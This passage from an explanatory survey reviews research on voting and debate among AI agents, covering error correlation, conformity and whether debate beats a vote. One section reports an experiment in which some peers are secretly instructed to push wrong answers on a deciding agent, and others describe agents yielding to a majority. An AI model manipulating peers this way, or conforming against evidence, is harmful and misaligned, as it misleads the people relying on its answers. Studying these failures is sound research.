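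Douven also shows that contamination, where a model's training data contains a question's answer, can distort comparisons. On an initial set of 208 questions, many of which predated the end of some models' training data, the average of five small models had a Brier score 35.8% worse than the average of ten commercial ones. On the 94 later questions, the gap was 8.9%. Models that have learned the same outcomes get the same questions right, so old questions can mislead about both accuracy and error correlation.

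### Attempts to make agents err differently

Raising the sampling temperature is the easiest remedy, but it does little about mistakes that a model makes consistently. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four yes/no tasks, including fact checking and code review. They estimated latent correlation, which treats each vote as the result of an underlying continuous score and is usually higher than the error correlation. The median latent correlation between samples from one model at a temperature of 0.7 was 1.00. Voting among three such samples reduced the average loss, a cost-weighted error rate, by only 0.001.

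In Kohli's panel, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 left the effective number almost unchanged, at 2.17, and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. Repeated sampling worked much better for PaLM-540B on GSM8K, probably because its arithmetic errors varied from sample to sample.

Using model families from different developers reduces the correlation more. Li and Hai found an average latent correlation of about 0.6 between families. If every agent has accuracy p, they give the error rate of a majority vote among unlimited agents as Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the latent correlation. If each agent is wrong 20% of the time and ρ is 0.6, the majority is still wrong about 14% of the time.

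However, family is a rough guide to which models share mistakes. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.603, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best model from each company lowered the effective number to 1.93.

Lowering the correlation between models' errors may also do little to stop them from accepting the same false claims. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. Pairs from different families had an error correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs within a family. Yet they jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs within a family. With another type of classifier, mixing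 families raised joint acceptance from 8.4% to 8.9%.

How often two models make the same mistake depends on their error rates as well as the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, both accept 9.8% of them at a correlation of 0.36 and 8.2% at 0.26. If the second model instead accepts 25%, the joint figure at 0.26 rises to 9.5%, which removes most of the benefit of the lower correlation.

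A group of models of unequal quality can score lower than its best member. Chen tested votes among all 455 possible trios of 15 models. On average, a trio scored 10 points below its best member on hard questions and 2 points below it on easier ones. Among models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three samples from the best one by an average of 2.7 points. In *SLMJury* (2026), which used small models as judges, the best of ten three-model panels beat the best single judge by only 0.06 points.

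Giving agents different roles has an uneven effect on how correlated their errors are. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) assigned the roles of skeptic, advocate and domain expert. Over six test sets, the error correlation was 0.858 between advocate and domain expert and 0.516 between skeptic and advocate. The skeptic-advocate correlation ranged from 0.288 on one set to 0.983 on another. The agents spoke in turn, so discussion may have created some of the correlation.

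A role can also make an agent less accurate. In *MARS* (2025), giving personas to the agents that reviewed answers brought a marginal improvement on MMLU and none elsewhere. Aggressive reviewers often criticized correct answers, which could lead the final agent to change them. *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (2025) reports a similar result for agents that label passages of text.

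Giving models different evidence could help when they make the same mistake because they all lack the same information. Two of the hardest Colombian law questions concerned a government resolution that none of the models received. No model answered the first question correctly, and only one answered the second correctly. More votes could not have supplied the missing text, but a single agent with access to it might have answered both questions correctly.

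Giving agents separate documents has less direct support than the other remedies. *More Debate, Same Evidence* identifies shared evidence as one cause of its agents' limits, but does not measure how much they would gain from separate documents. Dividing the evidence also has a likely drawback, since an agent that sees only part of it may be less accurate. If only one agent has the decisive document, the others may outvote it when all votes count equally.

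### When agreement is a strong signal

Agreement between different models can still be good evidence that an answer is right. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 solve the same problems once each, without seeing one another's work. All four agreed on 85% of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500, and their shared answer was right 99.5% of the time.

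Liu also used agreement among different models to choose from 12 solutions by Qwen3-235B. This method scored 72.6% on 674 olympiad problems, compared with 65.4% for self-consistency. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, it scored 56.7% and self-consistency scored 36.7%, a difference of only six answers out of 30.

These models' errors were correlated, at 0.47 between models from different families, 0.52 within a family and 0.68 between samples from one model. By the formula, four agents with a correlation of 0.47 are equivalent to only 1.7 independent agents. Their unanimous answers were more reliable than this suggests because models that failed on a mathematics problem tended to give different wrong answers.

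Liu therefore separates how often agents are wrong together from how often they then give the same wrong answer. Suppose four agents are all wrong together on 10% of questions, and each then independently has a 30% chance of giving the most tempting wrong answer. All four give that answer on 10% × 0.3⁴ of questions, or 0.08%. If the chance is 90%, they all give it on 6.6% of questions, even though the error correlation is the same.

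The panel was unanimously wrong on 0.4% of the MATH-500 problems, but on 3.0% of GPQA Diamond and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro, which are both multiple-choice tests. Unanimous answers were right 76.9% of the time on GPQA Diamond and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro. In some of the shared mistakes on GPQA Diamond, every model had applied the same convention, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit. Differences in prompting or scoring may have affected the MMLU-Pro figures. The panel scored only 45.8% on that test, while Chen measured 85.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone on 200 of its questions.

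The favorable and unfavorable findings also use different baselines. Liu mainly compares a panel of different models with repeated samples from one model, while the nine-judge and Colombian law results compare a vote with the panel's best member. A mixed panel can beat repeated samples from one model and still lose to its own best member. Liu reports that voting does not beat the strongest member when the models differ greatly in accuracy.

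Agreement among one model's samples is a weaker signal of correctness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined 265,000 samples on GPQA Diamond and AIME questions. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, and agreement was least useful for the most consistent frontier model.

Question format affects both kinds of shared failure. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 GPQA Diamond questions, there were 10 questions on which every model failed, compared with none when the options were present. Without options, a model can't reach the right answer by guessing from a short list, so it is more likely that no model in the group will find it. But wrong answers can also vary more, so it is less likely that all the models will agree on the same one.

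## How debate among models works

Debate among peers gives an agent a chance to correct a mistake before the group decides, but it can also lead an agent to give up a correct answer.

### The original procedure

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, introduced the procedure that many later experiments follow:

1. Each agent answers the question alone and writes out its reasoning.
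2. A program copies the other agents' replies into a new prompt for each agent and asks for an updated answer.
3. The agents reply, and the program repeats step 2 for a set number of rounds.
4. The answer on which the agents agree becomes the group answer.

Most of their experiments used three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds. In one example, a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent correctly found 175 + 140 + 280 = 595 gems, while another guessed the number of rubies and got 225. After reading the correct solution, the second agent corrected the number of rubies but miscounted the emeralds and got 560. It reached 595 only after reading the other agent's answer again.

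Unlike a vote, a debate can also produce a correct answer that no agent gave at first. When asked how long an interrupted download would take, ChatGPT answered 120 minutes and Google's Bard answered 100. After reading Bard's reply, ChatGPT reworked the problem and got the correct answer, 160 minutes.

The wording of the prompt affects how quickly agents agree. One version asked each agent to update its answer based on the other agents' opinions, and another told each agent to use those opinions only as additional advice. With the second version, the agents took longer to agree but ended with better answers.

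Compared with a single answer, debate raised accuracy from 67.0% to 81.8% on short calculations, from 77.0% to 85.0% on GSM8K and from 63.9% to 71.1% on MMLU. These gains are now mainly of historical interest because the model dates from March 2023 and each test used only 100 questions. A plain vote among three agents reached 81.0% on GSM8K, so half of the gain there needed no discussion. Du and colleagues noted that agents sometimes agreed on a wrong answer and then confidently affirmed it.

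### One round with five agents

In the earlier five-agent example, A and B correctly favor Yes, while C, D and E favor No. If every agent reads the other four answers, the two correct agents each see three votes for No and one for Yes, while the three wrong agents each see a two-to-two tie.

Suppose each agent sees only the others' votes and moves its probability halfway to the share of the others that voted Yes. For example, B starts at 0.60 and one of the other four agents voted Yes, so B moves halfway to 0.25. The last column of the table shows the results if the agents instead see one another's probabilities and move halfway to the average of the other four.

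| Agent | Probability of Yes at the start | Yes votes among the other four | After seeing votes | After seeing probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.60 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.45 | 2 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| D | 0.45 | 2 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| E | 0.40 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

When the agents see only votes, B switches to No, making the vote 4 to 1 for No. In a second round, A sees four votes for No and its probability for Yes falls to 0.29, which makes the wrong answer unanimous. When the agents see probabilities instead, C and D switch to Yes and E ends up undecided, so the group gets the right answer.

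This example shows why two debates that start from the same answers can end differently, depending on what the program passes on. Language models do not follow the example's fixed formula, though. They also respond to arguments, so A's reasons could change C's and D's answers even if A states no probability.

### Who reads whose answers

If every agent reads every other agent's reply, each of N agents reads N − 1 replies per round. Five agents read 20 replies in total, and ten agents read 90. To keep prompts short in larger groups, Du and colleagues had a model summarize the other agents' replies, which also improved accuracy.

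In a sparse layout, each agent reads only a few others. If the five agents form a ring in alphabetical order and read only their two neighbors, the total number of replies read drops to 10. A and B then each see one Yes and one No. Under the halfway rule for votes, they move to 0.70 and 0.55, so both keep the right answer, although the group still votes 3 to 2 for No. A sparse layout can stop a correct minority from adopting a mistaken majority's answer, but fewer agents read the minority's reasons. In this example, only B and E would read A's reasons.

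In a central layout, one agent reads all the other answers and decides alone. This needs the fewest replies, but the group's answer depends on how well that agent resists bad arguments.

The order of speaking matters too. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) had agents speak in turn by default, and later speakers often just polished the first one's draft. Requiring every agent to write its own draft before reading the others raised accuracy on StrategyQA by an average of 3.3 points. A stricter version, which banned conversation and showed each agent only the solutions from the previous turn, raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Telling agents to be critical made little difference (1.1 points), and having them share their reasoning without final answers lowered accuracy by 6.4 points.

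### Roles, confidence and past cases

Researchers often assign roles to the agents in a debate, hoping they will notice different things. When Du and colleagues told their agents to act as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician, accuracy on MMLU rose from 71.1% to 74.2%. But the test used only 100 questions, and the difference is smaller than the standard error of either score. Later experiments with roles have had mixed results, as the figures on error correlation showed.

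Agents can also state how confident they are, so that the others can give more weight to confident answers. This helps only if stated confidence tracks accuracy. GPT-3.5 reported high confidence in every answer, even when its copies disagreed. Du and colleagues suggested looking instead at how easily an agent changes its answer, because agents were hard to persuade when all copies had given the same answer. However, this measure would not distinguish knowledge from a mistake that the model makes consistently.

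Another option is to give agents a memory of past cases. A program stores questions with known answers, finds the ones most similar to the new question and adds them to the prompt. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *L-MAD* with single agents on questions about the Japanese Civil Code, using six solved examples per question. Accuracy rose from 80.9% to 83.5% for Qwen3-30B-A3B but fell for the other three models, with the largest drop for Llama3.1-8B, from 71.9% to 63.4%. In a debate, one misleading case can also mislead the whole group if all agents receive the same past cases.

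### How a debate ends

A debate can continue until enough agents agree, or it can stop after a set number of rounds, when the agents vote. Kaesberg and colleagues compared seven rules for ending a debate among three Llama 3 8B agents, each with its own expert role.

Three of the rules required consensus, from more than 50% of the agents, more than 66% or all of them. With three agents, two are enough to meet either of the lower thresholds, so those rules hardly differ. The other four rules were votes, held after three turns of discussion:

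- In a simple vote, each agent picks one answer.
- In a ranked vote, each agent orders the answers from best to worst.
- In a cumulative vote, each agent divides up to 25 points among the answers.
- In an approval vote, each agent supports as many answers as it likes.

Approval voting failed to produce a decision 59% of the time, because the agents approved so many answers that the vote tied. The table's average for voting excludes this method. "One agent" means a single agent that reasons step by step.

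| Test | One agent | Consensus | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 53.1 | 54.0 | 51.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 32.2 | 36.0 | 31.1 |
| GPQA (knowledge) | 29.9 | 31.0 | 29.7 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 53.8 | 43.6 | 56.7 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning) | 55.5 | 58.4 | 58.6 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 28.4 | 54.8 |

Consensus was better on the three knowledge tests by an average of 2.8 points, and voting was better on the other three by 13.2 points. Kaesberg and colleagues therefore recommend consensus for knowledge questions and voting for reasoning.

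The evidence for the second half of that advice is thin. The two methods performed about equally on StrategyQA. The large gap on MuSR arose because the small model failed to follow the prompt, both alone and under the consensus rules, and it disappeared with the larger Llama 3 70B, which did follow the prompt. The only remaining evidence is from SQuAD 2.0, where voting did better overall but consensus did better on questions that the text does not answer. Debates there also averaged 1.42 rounds under consensus and 3.38 under voting, so the rule for ending the debate may not explain the whole difference.

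Nguyen and colleagues compared consensus with voting, using 264 yes/no questions about whether a statement follows from given articles of the Civil Code. Each debate had three agents running on the same model. Under consensus, all three had to agree, but two were enough once the debate reached its turn limit. Under voting, the agents ranked the answers after a fixed period of discussion.

| Model | One agent | Consensus | Voting |
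|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2% | 88.6% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9% | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.6% | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 71.9% | 64.5% | 68.5% |

Consensus did better with the two larger models and voting with the two smaller ones. Nguyen and colleagues' explanation is that larger models find the flaws in one another's arguments, while smaller ones agree too readily. The pattern is plausible, but it rests on four models and gaps of 2 to 4 points. A score on 264 questions has a standard error of 2 to 3 points. "Larger" is also a loose description of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only about a tenth of its parameters for each token. The table shows more clearly that debate under either rule helped two of the models and lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B.

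Requiring agents to agree also removes split votes, which can be a useful warning that the answer may be wrong. For mid-range models, unanimous votes were right about 70% of the time and split votes only 48% of the time.

### How discussion spreads mistakes

In one of the legal debates, three agents were asked whether the law implies that a creditor who holds land as a pledge pays the costs of managing it unless the contract provides otherwise. All three correctly answered Yes. In the second round, one agent objected that the article they had been given did not contain the exception. The other two repeated the objection, and the group changed its answer to No.

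Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, measured how often discussion makes a group worse. They formed ten different groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each group debated 100 questions from each of three test sets for two rounds, and the experiment was repeated five times. The table gives the accuracy of a majority vote before and after debate for six of the groups.

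| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| 1 of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

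Accuracy fell after debate in all ten groups on CommonsenseQA, in seven on MMLU and in four on GSM8K. Many of the changes are within the margin of error, but the largest losses, of 8 to 12 points, are not. Debate lowered the accuracy of three Llama agents on every test, by 3.4 to 4.4 points. Replacing one Llama agent with Mistral-7B, by far the weakest of the three models tested, increased the losses to between 6.8 and 8.2 points.

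When agents changed their answers, they more often switched from right to wrong than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues told the agents they would receive a payoff for each correct answer, but the agents did not keep right answers more often.

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested what makes peers persuasive. They used a central layout, in which one agent read the answers of five peers and then decided. Some of the peers had secret instructions to argue for a particular wrong answer. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4o as the deciding agent on economics and psychology questions from MMLU-Pro, and of the reasoning model o4-mini in the same role on questions about race from BBQ. In these BBQ questions,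 the text does not say who did the thing being asked about, so the right answer is "unknown".

| Misleading peers out of five | GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | o4-mini, BBQ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 99.0% |
| 2 | 73.5% | 98.6% |
| 3 | 66.0% | 66.8% |
| 5 | 41.5% | 27.8% |

Two misleading peers lowered accuracy only slightly, but it dropped sharply once misleading peers were in the majority. Stronger peers were also more persuasive. With three misleading peers, Qwen2.5 7B scored 29.9% on MMLU-Pro when the peers were copies of itself and 22.6% when they ran on the larger Qwen2.5 14B. A single misleading peer had more influence if it wrote more. The accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B on BBQ questions whose text contains the answer fell by about 10 points when the peer wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence.

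These figures probably overstate the danger in an ordinary debate. The prompt required the deciding agent to choose an answer "based on the responses generated by other agents" without explaining its reasons, which encouraged it to follow those agents. But models that share a mistake will back the same wrong answer even without secret instructions.

### Following the majority without evidence

Agents may follow a majority even when it tells them nothing. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave every agent in a group one of two arbitrary options, neither of them better than the other. One agent at a time then saw what all the others had chosen and chose again. If m is the share of agents with the first option minus the share with the second, the probability of choosing the first option was close to:

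P(m) = ½(1 + tanh(βm))

The number β, called the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. If the group is split 60 to 40, a model picks the more popular option about 60% of the time when β is 1 and 77% of the time when β is 3. When β is above 1, a small lead tends to grow.

In the study, published in *Science Advances* in 2026, whole groups could reach agreement up to a size of about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. The study did not test whether agents resist a majority that is wrong, as Öz (2026) pointed out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*. It still suggests caution about unanimous debates, because most debates have only a handful of agents, and groups of that size can agree even on a meaningless choice.

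Instructions to get along only partly explain why agents conform. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), agents with a private objection joined a group conversation. Across eight models, removing a statement that the others seemed supportive lowered the conformity rate by 3.2 points on average, and removing the goal of fitting in lowered it by 14 points. Agents still conformed when the prompt contained neither. Afterwards, they underestimated the share of others who had the same objection, which was 80%, by 14 to 38 points.

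Newer models also conform, but not to everything. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They asked each model 100 times to fill the blank in a sentence, then had it choose between the word it had given most often and another word. In some trials, the prompt also listed invented participants who had all picked the word the model chose less often.

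With ten such participants, the models chose that word 49 points more often if they had sometimes written it themselves, 30 points more often if they had never written it but it was close in meaning to their favorite, and no more often if its meaning was very different. With only one participant, the increase for a word they had sometimes written was 22 points. Several words can suit these sentences, so switching was not necessarily a mistake. Still, the result suggests that agents yield most easily on questions where their own answers already vary. In the five-agent example, B, at 0.60, would be easier to sway than A, at 0.90.

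The same openness can spread right answers. Zou (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, studied more than 10,000 groups of agents that exchanged messages and revised their opinions. On mathematics questions, discussion made the groups more accurate, and agents with the right answer influenced the others most. This fits the results of Wynn and colleagues, whose debates did the least harm on GSM8K and the most consistent harm on CommonsenseQA. An agent can recheck a calculation in another agent's reply, but it often can't check a claim about everyday life in the same way.

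## Whether debate improves on a vote

Discussion can spread wrong answers as well as right ones, so a debate is worth the extra computation only if its final answer is right more often than a vote among agents that never read one another's replies.

### Five agents and seven test sets

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li compared debate with voting using five copies of a small model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama3.1-8B. The seven test sets were arithmetic expressions, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, the professional medicine and formal logic subjects from MMLU, HellaSwag, and HH-RLHF. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a text, and HH-RLHF tests whether it can pick the more helpful and less harmful of two chatbot replies.

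The debates had two, three or five rounds of revision and used a sparse, central or full layout. In the full layout, every agent read every other agent's answers. The vote used for comparison counted only the agents' first answers. It needed five replies per question, while a two-round debate in the full layout needed fifteen.

The table gives average accuracy in percent, with and without the arithmetic questions.

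| Method | Qwen, all seven sets | Qwen, without arithmetic | Llama, all seven sets | Llama, without arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 70.5 | 62.0 | 60.2 |
| Full debate, 2 rounds | 73.8 | 73.4 | 69.3 | 67.2 |
| Full debate, 5 rounds | 70.5 | 71.1 | 67.6 | 64.7 |
| Sparse debate, 2 rounds | 73.3 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 67.4 |
| Central debate, 2 rounds | 65.5 | 69.3 | 60.9 | 58.9 |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9 | 73.2 | 72.4 | 69.7 |

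On all seven sets, the vote beat the best debate by 3.1 points for Qwen and 2.5 points for Llama. Extra rounds of debate mostly lowered accuracy, and the central layout did worse than a single agent.

The result for Qwen depends heavily on the 100 arithmetic questions. A single Qwen agent got 81% of them right, the vote 99% and the two-round full debate only 76%. Without the arithmetic questions, that debate and the vote are level. The paper's tables give different scores for the debate on formal logic, four questions apart out of 126, and the lower score would put the debate at 72.9% instead of 73.4%. For Llama, the vote still leads the best debate by 2.3 points without arithmetic. Debate therefore brought no gain over a vote, which takes much less computation, but the results don't show that a vote is better on every kind of question.

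Results were similar with stronger models. With Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K, the vote scored 94.3%, the best debate 94.0%, and a single agent 75.7%. With three GPT-4 agents, the vote and a one-round debate scored within a point of each other on all four sets tested.

Choi, Zhu and Li also found that earlier papers may have overstated the benefit of debate because of how they extracted answers. When they extracted Qwen's GSM8K answers with the program that Du and colleagues had used, debate scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0%. When they told the agents to put the final answer in a fixed format with curly brackets, the vote scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%. The older program had missed many correct answers, so some of debate's apparent gain may have come from replies that were easier for a program to read.

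### Why debate might leave accuracy unchanged

To explain their results, Choi, Zhu and Li model an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one has a belief of 3/5 in the right answer and gives it with that probability. In each round, the agent reads a set of answers, including its own, and for each one adds 1 to that answer's count.

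Suppose five such agents all read all five answers. On average, three of the five answers are right, so the expected counts after one round are 6 to 4, and the expected belief is still 0.6. In general, if an agent has a total count of A and a belief of p, and reads N answers that are each right with probability p, then:

E(new belief) = (pA + pN) / (A + N) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. Under the theorem, a debate can move a group toward the truth or away from it, but on average it doesn't raise an agent's chance of being right.

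The group's answer can still get worse. The table follows the five agents through one round.

| Right answers among the five | Probability | Each agent's new belief | Chance that the next vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | 0.8 | 94.2% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 0.7 | 83.7% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 0.6 | 68.3% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 0.5 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.4 | 31.7% |
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.3 | 16.3% |

The new beliefs average 0.6 when weighted by their probabilities, but a vote is now correct only 66.7% of the time on average, compared with 68.3% for a vote before the exchange. After a second round, this falls to 66.2%.

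The loss arises because all five agents have read the same answers and moved in the same direction, so they are more likely to be wrong together. If their belief in the correct answer rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the vote's accuracy increases by 15 percentage points, but if it falls from 0.6 to 0.5, accuracy drops by 18.

### Whether agents only count answers

The theorem requires each agent's belief to match the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads, including itself. Identical agents meet this condition when they all read one another's answers. Agents in a ring soon fail to meet it, because they read different answers and form different beliefs. In practice the difference may be small. When Choi, Zhu and Li reran single rounds of sparse debates on formal logic, average accuracy moved by less than 2.5 points each time.

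A more doubtful assumption is that agents only count answers, so that a careful proof and a bare guess have the same effect on a reader. If right answers counted one and a half times as much as wrong ones because they came with better arguments, the expected belief in the example would rise from 0.60 to 0.65 in one round. If wrong answers counted one and a half times as much as right ones, it would fall to 0.55.

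The paper's figures fit the assumption on some test sets and contradict it on others. On HellaSwag, a single Qwen agent was right 78.8% of the time, and the five agents averaged 79.0% after one round of debate and 78.7% after five. On arithmetic, accuracy fell from 81.4% for a single agent to 54.0% after one round, and on GSM8K it fell from 87.1% to 77.4%. The paper calls the curves "essentially flat", but they apparently start after the first round, so they omit these drops. On formal logic, average accuracy kept falling, from 49.4% after one round to 40.5% after five.

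Counting alone cannot explain such losses. Reading other agents' calculations somehow made Qwen worse at arithmetic, even though calculations are easy to check. Llama's average on arithmetic also fell in the first round, from 73.2% to 63.4%, although the group's final answers were better than a single agent's.

Other models of debate drop the counting assumption. *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* (2026) treats the other agents' replies as noisy evidence, which makes an agent more likely to answer correctly when it is informative and less likely when it is misleading or the agent uses it badly. Under this model, predicting whether a debate will help or harm requires some measure of how good the replies are.

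Some procedures fall outside the theorem. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that open-ended writing has no fixed list of answers to count and that a judge scores its quality on a continuous scale. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), only a leader reads the other agents' replies, and only when it is uncertain. The theorem neither rules out nor guarantees an average gain in these cases. The central layout in *Debate or Vote*, which also gave one agent a special position, had the worst results.

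### Protecting right answers

If debate is neutral on average, it needs a bias toward the truth to be useful. Choi, Zhu and Li tried two ways of using the majority as a stand-in for the truth. In one, an agent keeps its answer if it matched the majority in the previous round. In the other, an agent adopts the previous round's majority answer with 30% probability and otherwise answers afresh.

Both changes improved on plain debate. For Qwen, the best average rose from 73.8% to 76.3%, still slightly below the vote's 76.9%. This is unsurprising, since both rules pull the debate back toward the result of a vote.

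The paper also tests an ideal version in which an agent that gives the right answer keeps it for the rest of the debate. This raised the average to as much as 83.6%. Nobody could use this version in practice, because the program must already know the right answer, but the paper presents it as an upper bound on what such a bias could achieve.

The bound probably overstates what debate can achieve, because an agent that guesses again in every round has several chances to hit the right answer, which the program then keeps. On HH-RLHF, which has only two options, the ideal version scored up to 66.0%, while the vote scored 48.7%, about the same as guessing. Part of that gain may come from lucky guesses that no realistic debate could keep.

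### Questions that a vote gets wrong

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Martingale Curse*, argue that debate matters most when agents share a mistake. They searched six test sets and selected questions that a single agent consistently got wrong. Five-agent votes were right on 14.0% of these questions, and debates in the full, sparse and central layouts were right on about 22%.

Choosing questions this way favors debate. If a model's usual answer is wrong, a vote among its samples will nearly always be wrong too, so almost anything that makes the agents change their answers can help. The same changes could lower accuracy on the questions left out. If the hard questions are a fifth of a test, a gain of 8 points on them adds 1.6 points overall, and a loss of 2 points on the rest cancels it.

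Liu and colleagues also propose a new form of debate. Each agent privately states its own belief and predicts the average belief of the others. A program then grades each prediction with the Brier score and gives more weight to agents that predicted well. The reasoning is the same as for the surprisingly popular rule.

Their proof that this moves the group toward the truth assumes that the agent with the right answer predicts the others' mistake. An agent with an unusual wrong answer could predict the majority's answer just as well and gain the same weight. The program also creates dissenters deliberately, by setting most agents to give the model's most likely answer and giving a minority critical personas and more random sampling.

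With GPT-4o-mini, three rounds of the new procedure beat plain debate on the selected questions. The paper reports an average of 49.9%, but the six scores it lists average 43.3%, so the lead over the best plain debate is 13.6 points instead of 20.3. Results with the much larger Qwen3-235B were less stable. The new procedure averaged 62.7% with two rounds and 53.0% with five, and on a set of medical questions it scored 69.7% with two rounds and 27.1% with three. A single Qwen3-235B agent scored 52.8%, better than the vote (43.3%) and every plain debate (at most 47.5%).

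### Varied first answers and trained confidence

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, accept that plain debate does no better than a vote and try to change the conditions that keep it from doing better. They ran five copies of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B for five rounds, counting the initial answers as the first round.

One way to give a debate more varied first answers is to draw ten and pick five that include as many different ones as possible. With this change, the share of debates with at least one correct first answer rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama.

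The other change has agents state their confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards preferred behavior, to train the agents to state confidence that matched their accuracy and to use the others' confidence well. If confident answers are right more often, giving them more weight in the updates raises the expected belief in the right answer, as in the example where right answers count one and a half times as much.

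The table gives the averages of their scores, in percent, on GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag, MMLU, GPQA and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 71.4 | 65.4 |
| Plain debate | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Vote | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Debate with varied first answers | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Debate with both | 76.0 | 70.8 |

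With both changes, debate beats the vote by about two points, the clearest gain among the replies to Choi, Zhu and Li. But the vote had a smaller budget of five answers, while the full debate procedure produced ten candidates and then 20 revised answers. There was also no vote among agents that had received the extra training, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from discussion.

Variety among the first answers seems to matter little by itself. Over 26,624 plain debates per model, the correlation between the number of different first answers and the gain from debate was 0.070 for Qwen and 0.019 for Llama. Both correlations were statistically significant because the sample was large, but the stronger one explains only about 0.5% of the variation in the gain.

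### Teams of different models

Debate might help agents from different model families more than it helps copies of one model. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested this with 23 mostly small models from eleven developers, comparing debate with a vote that used the same number of replies.

The first test used teams of identical models. Three agents each answered once and revised twice, producing nine replies, and the control was a vote over nine independent samples. The table shows average accuracy in percent across the 23 models, with 100 questions per task.

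| Task | One agent | Debate | Vote over nine samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| Average | 80.4 | 84.4 | 84.8 |

Debate and voting each improved on a single answer by four points on average. The only statistically significant difference between them was on CommonsenseQA, where voting did better.

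Debate still scored lower than voting when teams combined different models. Across 80 teams of three different models, debate scored 1.04 points lower than a vote over nine samples from the same three models, and 0.93 points lower on a second set of questions. A team's accuracy depended mainly on how strong its members were. Teams of weak and mid-range models sometimes beat their best member by more than ten points on knowledge questions, but they did so more often by voting than by debating.

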